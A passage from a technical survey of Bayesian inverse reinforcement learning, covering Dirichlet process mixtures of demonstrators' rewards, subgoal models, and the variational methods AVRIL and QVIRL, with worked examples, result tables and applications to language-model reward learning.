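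A person then played a driving game in four styles, either avoiding or seeking collisions and either avoiding or tolerating driving off the road. The learner had to continue a new drive in one of these styles. Grouping the old drives worked much better than learning from the new drive alone, and better than pooling all the drives. But the styles were designed to be very different, which makes grouping easier.

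### A shared prior instead of groups

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a different compromise in 2011, in which each demonstrator has their own reward function, drawn from a shared prior. The learner infers this prior along with the rewards, starting from a hyperprior, which is a distribution over possible priors.

For example, suppose the learner has found that people's rewards for stopping at a café have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. One person's behaviour suggests a reward of 4, with an error variance of 1. If both distributions are Gaussian, the learner's estimate for this person is 2.5, halfway between the two. If observing more of this person's behaviour reduces the error variance to 0.1, the estimate rises to 3.7. The less data the learner has about a person, the more its estimate depends on everyone else's behaviour.

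Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested this on random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task. Their method lost less value than one that assumed a common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) credits them with the first theoretically sound formulation of the problem, but calls the inference intractable even for toy-sized MDPs. This criticism is fair for exact inference, but Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used sampling instead.

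A shared prior suits people who differ by degree, but it helps less when they fall into distinct types. If the learner fits a Gaussian prior to the drivers with weights of 3 and −3, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. It therefore favours weights near 0, which no driver has, over 3 and −3.

### The Chinese restaurant process

EM can represent distinct types, but someone has to choose the number of types, K. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes this choice with a Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over distributions. Each draw from it is a list of infinitely many reward functions with weights that add up to 1. When people's reward functions are drawn from the same list according to these weights, some people get the same one, and they form a group.

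The Chinese restaurant process describes the resulting groups without the infinite list. Trajectories are customers, and each table has one reward function:

1. The first customer sits at the first table.
2. When $n$ customers are already seated, the next one joins a table with $n_k$ customers with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$, or starts a new table with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$.
3. Each new table gets a reward function from an ordinary reward prior, such as a Gaussian.

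(In the Indian buffet process of the previous section, a customer can take several dishes. Here each customer sits at only one table.)

Customers are more likely to join fuller tables, and the concentration α controls how often new tables appear. Two customers share a table with probability 1/(1 + α). With 20 customers, the expected number of tables is 3.6 for α = 1 and 8.5 for α = 5. With 100 customers, these numbers rise to 5.2 and 15.7. So the number of groups can keep growing with the data, but more and more slowly.

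The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a seating plan. With α = 1, the chance that the second customer joins the first while the third sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The chance that the third joins the first while the second sits alone is also 1/2 × 1/3. A sampler can therefore remove any customer and reseat them as if they had arrived last.

### Sampling the groups and their rewards

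Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Here the unknowns are each trajectory's group and each group's reward. For a trajectory $X_m$, the rule is

$$P(c_m=k\mid\text{everything else})\propto\begin{cases}n_k\,p(X_m\mid R_k) & \text{for an existing group}\\ \alpha\,p(X_m\mid R_{new}) & \text{for a new group}\end{cases}$$

where $n_k$ counts the other trajectories in group $k$, and $R_{new}$ is a fresh draw from the reward prior.

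Suppose the other trajectories form groups of 6 and 3, and α = 1. The trajectory has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first group's reward, 0.10 under the second's and 0.05 under the new one:

| Group | Size or α | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Second | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| New | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The second group is the most probable, despite being half the size of the first, because its reward makes the trajectory five times as probable. For longer trajectories, group size hardly matters unless the rewards predict very similar behaviour. If one reward makes each action 1.5 times as probable as another does, the likelihood ratio after 40 actions is about 11 million.

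Choi and Kim's algorithm proposes a group using only the group sizes and α, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the example. It then accepts the move with probability min(1, new likelihood/old likelihood). It accepts every proposal to move from the first group to the second, but only a fifth of the proposals to move back. In the long run, this gives the same distribution as drawing directly from the probabilities in the table. This is a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm that updates the unknowns in turn, as Gibbs sampling does.

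After going through all the trajectories, the algorithm updates each group's reward by taking a small step up the gradient of the log posterior, adding random noise and applying the Metropolis-Hastings rule again. Choi and Kim's method converged faster than EM in their tests, mainly because EM has to solve a whole IRL problem for every group in each round.

The algorithm can also infer the reward behind a new trajectory without starting again. It averages the groups' rewards from all the samples, weighting each by the group's size and by how well the reward explains the new trajectory. It also includes a reward fitted to the new trajectory alone, with a weight proportional to α. The algorithm therefore allows for a new demonstrator who wants something that nobody in the data wanted, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that new demonstrators belong to a known group.

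### Drivers and Mario players

Choi and Kim compared their method with EM and with separate Bayesian IRL for each trajectory. On an 8 × 8 grid with three reward functions, neither grouping method did much better than separate fits with few trajectories. With more data both did better, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether EM was allowed three, six or nine groups.

The highway test had three simulated drivers. Two liked speed and avoided collisions but preferred different lanes, while the third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. The learner received three trajectories from each. These are averages over 10 datasets, and lower is better for lost value:

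| Method | Lost value, observed drives | Lost value, new drive | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian prior | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it was allowed exactly the right number of groups. It often got stuck at a local optimum with only two groups, so drivers with different goals shared a reward. Compared with fitting each driver separately, correct grouping improved the result by only about 0.17, while wrongly merging drivers worsened it by about 4. When it is unclear whether two people want the same thing, it is probably better to fit their rewards separately.

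The third test used the game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players. The Dirichlet process produced five groups. Choi and Kim then had a simulated player follow each group's reward in 20 random levels:

| Trajectories in the group | Weight on killing enemies | Weight on coins | Enemies killed | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 expert, 1 coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
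| 2 coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 2 enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 1 enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 3 player who avoids both | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

One of the coin collector's trajectories ended up with the expert's, and the enemy killer's were split between two groups. The first mistake is understandable because, although the expert and the coin collector have nearly opposite attitudes to enemies, they collect the same number of coins and differ by only 1.5 enemies per level. They would look alike in a level with few enemies. EM made more mistakes, even after 100 restarts.

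### Why the number of groups is unreliable

The number of groups that a Dirichlet process mixture infers may not match the number of kinds of people, however much data there is. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, drew data from a single bell curve and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves with α = 1. They prove that the posterior probability of one group, the correct number, goes to 0 as the amount of data grows.

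This happens because the prior odds of one customer sitting alone against none stay at about 1 to 1 as the number of customers $n$ grows, and the data do little to rule out a lone customer near the middle of the curve. Under the prior, seating one particular customer alone and the rest together is $n-1$ times less probable than seating all $n$ at one table, but any of the $n$ customers could be the one alone.

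Putting a prior on α can fix this. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove that the posterior then concentrates on the right number of groups for some kinds of data, provided that the groups don't overlap at all. The estimate of α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, which makes new tables rarer. The behaviour of different groups of people nearly always overlaps, so the proof doesn't directly cover mixtures of rewards. With realistic amounts of data, the choice of α may matter more than what happens in the limit, according to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022).

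An extra group does little harm if its reward is nearly the same as another's, as with the three copies in the puddle test.

### One person with several goals

A single person may also want different things at different times, but Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays the same throughout a trajectory. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, also 2012) uses the same restaurant process to divide up one demonstrator's behaviour. Each customer is a state-action pair, and each table is a subgoal. A subgoal's reward function is a positive constant in one state and zero everywhere else.

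The Gibbs sampler alternates between choosing a subgoal for each group of actions and choosing a group for each action. Michini and How consider only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so they can plan once for each of these states before sampling starts. The planning took 15.3 seconds in their tests, but each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 for Ramachandran and Amir's method. After five iterations, the time saved makes up for the time spent planning.

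They ran three experiments on a 20 × 20 grid:

- A demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. The sampler found all three, although after 100 iterations it was still unsure about actions that could have served more than one of them.
- A demonstrator followed a single reward built from distances to six places. The method matched the demonstrated actions as well as three single-reward algorithms did, even though its own assumptions were wrong.
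- A demonstrator went round a loop of four subgoals and ended where it began. The sampler found all four, and the single-reward algorithms never settled on a good fit.

Those algorithms fail on the loop because the demonstrator first leaves the starting state and later heads back to it. A reward that depends only on the current state can't represent "come back here after visiting the other three".

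All three experiments measured how well the method explained actions already in its data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) shows that the method predicts poorly in new states, because the restaurant process assigns subgoals by popularity alone. If 60 of 100 observed actions belong to one subgoal and 40 to another, the model gives the first a probability of about 60% in any new state, even one right next to the second subgoal. The method also ignores the order of the actions, which makes it hard to tell a change of goal from a mistake. Šošić and colleagues made actions more likely to share a subgoal if they are close together in space or time, and this version did significantly better than the original on every task they tried.

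### A parallel sampler, and what it could not separate

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) ran Choi and Kim's model on several processors. They used a 10 × 10 version of objectworld, the grid of coloured objects from the previous section, with 10 trajectories of 20 steps for each type of demonstrator. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of trajectories that two groupings treat alike and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

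With two types, the ordinary sampler found two groups and scored 1.000 after 500 sweeps through the data. Maximum entropy IRL scored 0, as any method with a single reward must, because it puts everyone in one group. EM or Choi and Kim's original algorithm would have been a more informative baseline.

The perfect score also depended on how long the sampler ran. After 300 sweeps, the index was 0.458 for α = 1, 3 and 5, with three groups in each case. It was 0.667 for α = 7 and 0.547 for α = 10, with four groups in both cases. Yet a separate run of only 100 sweeps scored 0.800. Katupilla and Lakshminath compared the values of α using a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

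The method grouped the demonstrations well but inferred the rewards poorly. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the inferred ones were on average 1.355 away from the true ones. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. The single-reward baseline was slightly closer, at 1.194. Katupilla and Lakshminath call the recovered weights accurate, which is hard to reconcile with these distances.

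Running in parallel made the sampler faster but eventually destroyed the groups:

| Processors | Seconds for 100 sweeps | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.035 |

Each processor handles some of the trajectories and updates its own copy of every group's reward. When the program combines the results, it treats two copies as the same group only if their weights agree to within one millionth. A typical random step changes a weight by about a hundredth, so the copies soon stop matching. With 16 processors, the program ended up with 16 to 18 groups for 20 trajectories. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting one process update all the rewards and send them to the others, which should fix this.

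Adding a third type caused a problem that better software would not solve, because the types were meant to like red, blue and black objects and the default grid had no blue ones. The "blue-lovers" could only avoid red, so they often behaved like the black-lovers, and the index was 0.58. Changing α did not improve it. Only one of 20 other random grids had all three colours, and the index there was 0.48. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the sampler found three groups in all runs, but on this second grid it kept them separate only briefly before merging the blue-lovers with the black-lovers again.

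### Groups that behave alike

The learner can separate two groups only if their rewards lead to visibly different behaviour. The assignment rule uses the data only through the likelihoods, so if two rewards give a trajectory the same likelihood, its assignment depends only on the group sizes. A driver from the first example who always picks medium speed provides no evidence about whether they like or dislike speed, however long the learner watches.

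It takes a lot of data to tell apart types of people who behave similarly. If a learner knows that one type of driver takes the highway 95% of the time and another 5%, it needs about two choices, on average, to reach odds of 50 to 1 about which type a driver is. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it needs about 190 choices to identify a driver of the first type with the same odds. Data from more drivers would help the learner estimate what each type wants, but it would still need those 190 choices from the driver in question. Watching that driver in situations where the two types would act more differently could reduce the number. On Katupilla and Lakshminath's grids, that would mean placing the objects to create such situations.

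Recent work often starts from behaviour instead. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, group them, and only then infer a reward for each group. One reason is that Bayesian mixtures are computationally hard to run when states and actions are continuous. EM has a similar limitation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that it has been confined to discrete states with few features, while records from schools and hospitals can have hundreds of continuous ones. In their tests, Mone and colleagues' method grouped trajectories better than a neural-network method that must be given the number of groups in advance, even when that number was correct. But similar trajectories may not share a goal, and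 two people who want the same thing but go about it differently can end up in separate groups, each with its own inferred reward.

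## AVRIL and QVIRL, two variational approximations

Sampling the posterior is slow outside small problems. Even Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk, which samples values instead of rewards, needed hours of training on tasks like balancing a pole. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Gradient methods make this search fast, even when the distribution depends on a neural network with many weights. But if no member of the family resembles the posterior, searching for longer doesn't help.

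### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(R)$ be the simple distribution. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(R)-\log p(R\mid D)\big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The learner can't compute it directly, because the posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$. But Bayes' rule says that $\log p(R\mid D)=\log p(D\mid R)+\log p(R)-\log p(D)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

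$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid R)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R\mid D)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so the bracketed part is a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, the log evidence. Since $\log p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, raising the bound lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The bound favours distributions whose rewards explain the demonstrations and penalises those far from the prior.

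In the first section's example of two candidate rewards, A and B, the demonstrator goes left three times and right once. With β = 2, the posterior probability of A is 0.98, and $\log p(D)$ is −3.18.

| Probability that $q$ gives to A | Lower bound | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.98 | −3.18 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.20 | 0.02 |

If $q$ rules out B altogether, the divergence is only 0.02. The divergence is an average over $q$, so it stays small when $q$ leaves out rewards that are unlikely but possible under the posterior. Variational approximations therefore tend to be too narrow, and ignoring correlations makes them narrower still. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 in the posterior and a correlation of 0.9, the closest pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations of only 0.44.

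### AVRIL's two networks

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning) for settings like hospitals, where the learner has only records of past decisions and can't experiment on patients. AVRIL uses a neural network called the reward encoder. For each state, or each state and action, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the reward. The prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

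The likelihood is the difficult part of the bound. To evaluate it, the learner would have to draw a reward from $q$ and compute its Q-values by planning. To improve $q$ by gradient methods, it would also have to differentiate through the planning, which is impractical in large environments. AVRIL instead trains a single Q-network alongside the encoder and puts its Q-values into the Boltzmann formula. Chan and van der Schaar admit that this is "theoretically suspect", because every reward function has its own Q-values and one network can't represent all of them.

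The two networks also need a connection. Otherwise the Q-network would learn to copy the demonstrator's actions, and the encoder would simply return the prior. AVRIL connects them through the Bellman equation. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$ and then action $a'$ in state $s'$, the Q-network implies a reward of

$$\delta=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

AVRIL encourages the encoder to give δ a high probability density. It maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

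$$\log\frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta Q(s,b))}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q(\delta)$$

where λ sets the strength of the connection. Each training step computes this sum on a batch of recorded steps and adjusts both networks along its gradient. It uses the next action that the demonstrator actually took, so it needs neither planning nor a model of the environment. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this makes AVRIL faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need.

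With only the first term, AVRIL would be behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. Adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it does change the implied reward δ, so the other terms constrain that constant. The prior also pushes the implied rewards towards zero, because the KL term includes a penalty of δ²/2 when the encoder's mean equals δ.

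### Control tasks and intensive care

Chan and van der Schaar first tested AVRIL on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the control tasks later used for ValueWalk. They gave it 1 to 15 demonstrations, keeping only every fifth or twentieth step. AVRIL could match the demonstrator on all three tasks, though some specialised imitation methods did so with fewer demonstrations.

The medical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with their condition and treatment recorded once a day. In one task the learner had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. In the other it also had to predict whether they would give antibiotics. Chan and van der Schaar report these accuracies on held-out patients:

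| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Energy-based distribution matching, the most accurate rival | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| New Q-network trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| AVRIL | 89.1% | 75.4% |

AVRIL predicted the doctors' decisions best, and the new Q-network did at least as well as behavioural cloning, so the inferred reward contained useful information. But accurate predictions of doctors' decisions don't show that a method would treat patients well or that its posterior has the right width.

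The inferred rewards looked plausible. The reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below the average for intensive care, and in a linear version of the model, blood pressure had the largest weight. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so Chan and van der Schaar also tested a 10 × 10 grid where only one corner had a reward. The posterior's standard deviation was low along the demonstrated routes and high elsewhere, as it should be. This is weak evidence, though, because AVRIL trains the encoder only on states that appear in the demonstrations. In a grid with separate parameters for each cell, the unvisited cells keep their initial values. The posterior mean was also high in two cells whose true reward was zero, reaching 80% and 50% of its value in the rewarded corner.

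### Why one Q-function makes AVRIL overconfident

The first section described two foragers who behave identically, although walking to the tree gives one a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 9. A full posterior would include both rewards. AVRIL's Q-network can hold only one set of Q-values, so it implies a single reward for the walk. The term $\lambda\log q(\delta)$ increases as the encoder's distribution concentrates on this number, as if it were a measurement of the reward.

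A small calculation shows how much this depends on λ. Suppose the demonstrations say nothing about some reward, so its posterior should equal the prior, with a variance of 1. If the Q-network implies a reward of 0, the encoder's best mean is also 0, and its variance $v$ affects the objective only through

$$\tfrac12(\log v-v)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log v$$

The first part comes from the prior and the second from the connection between the networks. For λ below 1, the maximum is at $v=1-\lambda$, so the variance is 0.9 when λ = 0.1, which is nearly right, but only 0.1 when λ = 0.9. Once λ reaches 1, the variance shrinks to zero. The learner has the same information about the reward in each case, so the change in confidence comes entirely from λ.

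Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern on a 3 × 3 grid where the prior's standard deviation was 66. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, although it should have been between 40 and 64 according to samples from ValueWalk. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight cells. The collapse came at a lower λ than in the calculation above, perhaps because several actions in each cell constrain the same reward. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that the AVRIL paper doesn't explain how to choose λ.

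Their other objection is to AVRIL's main attraction, which is that it needs no model of the environment. Without a model, the learner gets no evidence about places the demonstrator avoids, and Bajgar and colleagues argue that IRL then loses much of its advantage over behavioural cloning. A hospital may have to work without one, since nobody can try out treatments on patients just to see the effects.

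### QVIRL's joint distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL) fits a distribution to the Q-values and then derives the distribution of rewards from it. In a gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues use one large Gaussian with a mean for every value and a covariance for every pair. In larger environments, a neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and an embedding $e$, a short list of numbers that determines which Q-values are correlated:

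$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a),Q(s',a')\big)=\sigma(s,a)\,\sigma(s',a')\,k\big(e(s,a),e(s',a')\big)$$

Here $k$ is a squared exponential kernel like the one in the section on Gaussian processes, scaled so that $k(e,e)=1$.

The covariances are needed because demonstrations reveal the gaps between Q-values but not their overall level. Suppose the Q-values of two actions in a state each have a standard deviation of 5. The gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.7 if their correlation is 0.99, but 7.1 if they are independent. A learner that assumes independence therefore can't combine a precise estimate of the gap with high uncertainty about the level.

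### Clark's approximation for the maximum

QVIRL derives the reward from Q-values using the Bellman equation, which contains the value of the best next action. That value is the maximum of several Gaussian variables, so its distribution isn't Gaussian and has no convenient formula. QVIRL approximates it with a method Charles Clark published in 1961.

For two variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, let ω be the standard deviation of their difference and let $\nu=(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\omega$. The mean of the larger one is exactly

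$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu)+\mu_2\Phi(-\nu)+\omega\,\varphi(\nu)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(ν) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ν. A similar formula gives the variance. For two independent standard normals, ω is 1.41 and ν is 0, so the mean of the maximum is 1.41 × 0.40 = 0.56, and the variance is 0.68. Clark's method then pretends that the maximum is a Gaussian with this mean and variance, compares it with the third variable, and continues until it has included them all. With three independent standard normals, it gives a mean of 0.848, where the exact answer is 0.846.

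A simpler approach is to use the Q-value of the action with the highest mean. In the example with two actions, this gives 0 instead of 0.56, because it ignores the chance that the other action is better. With γ = 0.9, the reward that QVIRL infers for the previous step would then be 0.51 too high. The error is small if one action is clearly the best, or if the uncertainty mostly affects all the actions' Q-values equally. For example, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two Q-values, the mean of the maximum is only 0.06. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler approach worked well in most cases, though on a 3 × 3 grid it caused errors in two cells, where the learner was unsure about the best next action. They suggest starting with it in new implementations.

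Once a Gaussian replaces the maximum, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. If the action leads to a known next state with value $V$, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_Q^2-2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V)+\gamma^2\sigma_V^2$$

The middle term is why QVIRL also needs covariances between different states. When $Q$ and $V$ rise and fall together, the reward can be fairly certain even if both values are uncertain.

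### The likelihood and the prior

The learner also needs the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over its uncertainty about the Q-values. This average has no exact formula either. For two actions whose Q-values differ by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$, QVIRL uses

$$P(a\mid s)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\beta m}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2s^2/\pi^2}}\right)}$$

With β = 2 and $m$ = 1, the formula gives the familiar 88% if the learner is certain of the gap, and 70% if $s$ = 2. Bajgar and colleagues checked the formula against averages of 10,000 random samples and found it reasonably accurate, though less so at low correlations. Using random samples during training made it unstable.

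QVIRL takes the logarithm of this average probability, whereas the evidence lower bound contains the average of the logarithm. In the example with $s$ = 2, the first is about −0.36 and the second about −0.93. QVIRL's objective is therefore not a true lower bound, and it penalises uncertainty less than the evidence lower bound does. This should work against the usual tendency of variational approximations to be too narrow.

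The penalty for moving away from the prior is easier to compute, since the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. In a gridworld, QVIRL computes it over all states and actions. In continuous environments, it uses a batch of demonstrated steps plus others, such as steps from the apprentice's own attempts at the task. Without these extra steps, QVIRL would learn nothing about states outside the demonstrations. The continuous version also needs a weight on the prior term. Unlike AVRIL's λ, this weight doesn't tie the reward to a single Q-function, and Bajgar and colleagues report that the method is robust to the weight's value.

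Outside gridworlds, the prior is a Gaussian process. The Atari kernel compares screens by the image patches and motion described earlier, as well as by raw pixels and coarse patterns of brightness. It multiplies a weighted sum of these four comparisons by a comparison of the actions, so two situations have similar rewards under the prior if the screens look and move alike and the player presses similar buttons. Bajgar and colleagues kept the Atari kernel fixed, but they adjusted the kernel's length scales and variance during training for Lunar Lander and the driving task.

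### A comparison on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. They drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each from a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 2. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. For each grid, they used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as a proxy for the true posterior.

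| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true rewards (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

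QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's missed it nearly half the time. A correctly centred Gaussian would miss as often as AVRIL if its standard deviation were 43% of the correct value.

However, good coverage was easy to achieve in this test because the true rewards were drawn from the prior. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have had 90% coverage. Its log density would have averaged about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43, so the demonstrations provided little information about most cells. The coverage figures therefore show mainly that QVIRL stays uncertain where it should and AVRIL doesn't. The distances from ValueWalk are a better test of what each method learned from the data. QVIRL is much closer than AVRIL on rewards, but only a little closer on predicted actions.

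QVIRL's own authors ran this comparison and used their own sampler as the reference. They did take steps to be fair to AVRIL. They gave it knowledge of the environment, which the original version lacks, and chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids. The learner also knew the true β and the true prior, which it wouldn't in practice. (A later section covers QVIRL's results with the wrong β.)

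The difference also affected behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues found the optimal policy for each method's mean reward and measured its return under the true reward, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. ValueWalk scored 75, QVIRL 71 and AVRIL −22. AVRIL normally chooses actions with its Q-network, so its score reflects the quality of its inferred rewards, not of the policy it would usually follow. QVIRL's posterior can also guide cautious planning and the choice of new demonstrations, as later sections describe.

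### Lunar Lander, highway driving and Atari

Larger tasks have no reference posterior, so Bajgar and colleagues measured how well the apprentice performed and how well it predicted held-out actions. They compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function.

In Lunar Lander and on a simulated highway with other traffic, QVIRL matched the demonstrator after fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods needed 15 demonstrations to catch up in Lunar Lander and only 3 on the highway, though their results still varied more. QVIRL also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, when the other methods were overfitting. Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, so QVIRL keeps most of the speed advantage over MCMC.

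In the Atari games, the learner saw only the pixels on the screen and 20 demonstrations for each game:

| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

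QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn in both games, given the variation between runs. AVRIL did reasonably well in Space Invaders but poorly in Pong, where its results varied widely, with a standard error of 9.7 points.

QVIRL's main advantage was in log-likelihood, partly because it averages over its uncertainty and so rarely gives a very low probability to the action the demonstrator chose. Both games have six actions, and guessing uniformly among them would give a log-likelihood of −1.8 per action. If the table's figures are also averages per action, all four methods predicted worse than guessing. An agent can still play Pong well without predicting the demonstrator's actions well, because several buttons have the same effect. The Atari results therefore show that QVIRL can handle images, but not that its posterior is accurate on these games.

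### AVRIL's objective in language models

AVRIL's objective is easy to apply to a language model's choices. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added, so the lack of an environment model is not a problem.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the objective to learn rewards from pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred. Their model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after each token. Across three datasets and two base models, it identified the preferred response 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points more often than the standard method, which learns only from the difference in reward between the two responses. Removing two parts of the objective, the prior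 and the connection between rewards and Q-values, lowered accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and model.

However, they helped by regularising the training, not by measuring uncertainty. When Cai and colleagues then trained a language model with the learned reward, they used only its mean. The resulting models were also hard to tell apart from those trained with the standard reward. On the dataset of helpful responses, the new model won 1.8% of comparisons, lost 1.0% and tied the rest.

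Cai and Yuan's *X-KD* (2026) applied the same objective to distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The gains over the corresponding ordinary methods were mostly small; one summarisation score, for example, rose from 13.62 to 13.81. Training returns the small model and discards the reward distribution.

That distribution probably contained almost no information anyway. Cai and Yuan set λ to 0.001, and their Q-value computation keeps the implied reward between about −1 and 1. If the prior is a standard normal, the best encoder then has a mean within about 0.001 of zero and a variance between 0.999 and 1, nearly identical to the prior. The Bayesian part then adds only a very small penalty on differences between the probabilities that the small model gives to successive tokens. Performance was best at λ = 0.001 and fell at lower and higher values. Cai and Yuan list this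 sensitivity as a limitation.

Other work on language models does use posterior uncertainty, but with different objectives. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer what a model's training rewarded by comparing its responses with those of the model before that training. They treat each response as a single action, make the reward a weighted sum of text features, and fit an independent Gaussian to each weight. They then use the variance of the reward to flag prompts that are unlike the training data. This variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from the training data. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the variance of a linear reward grows as the features move away from zero, whether or not the inferred reward is wrong there. For further training, Bou and colleagues also use only the posterior mean.

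*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier Bayesian reward models that use uncertainty when selecting the best of several responses, to avoid picking ones that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

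## Bayesian REX, which infers rewards from ranked demonstrations

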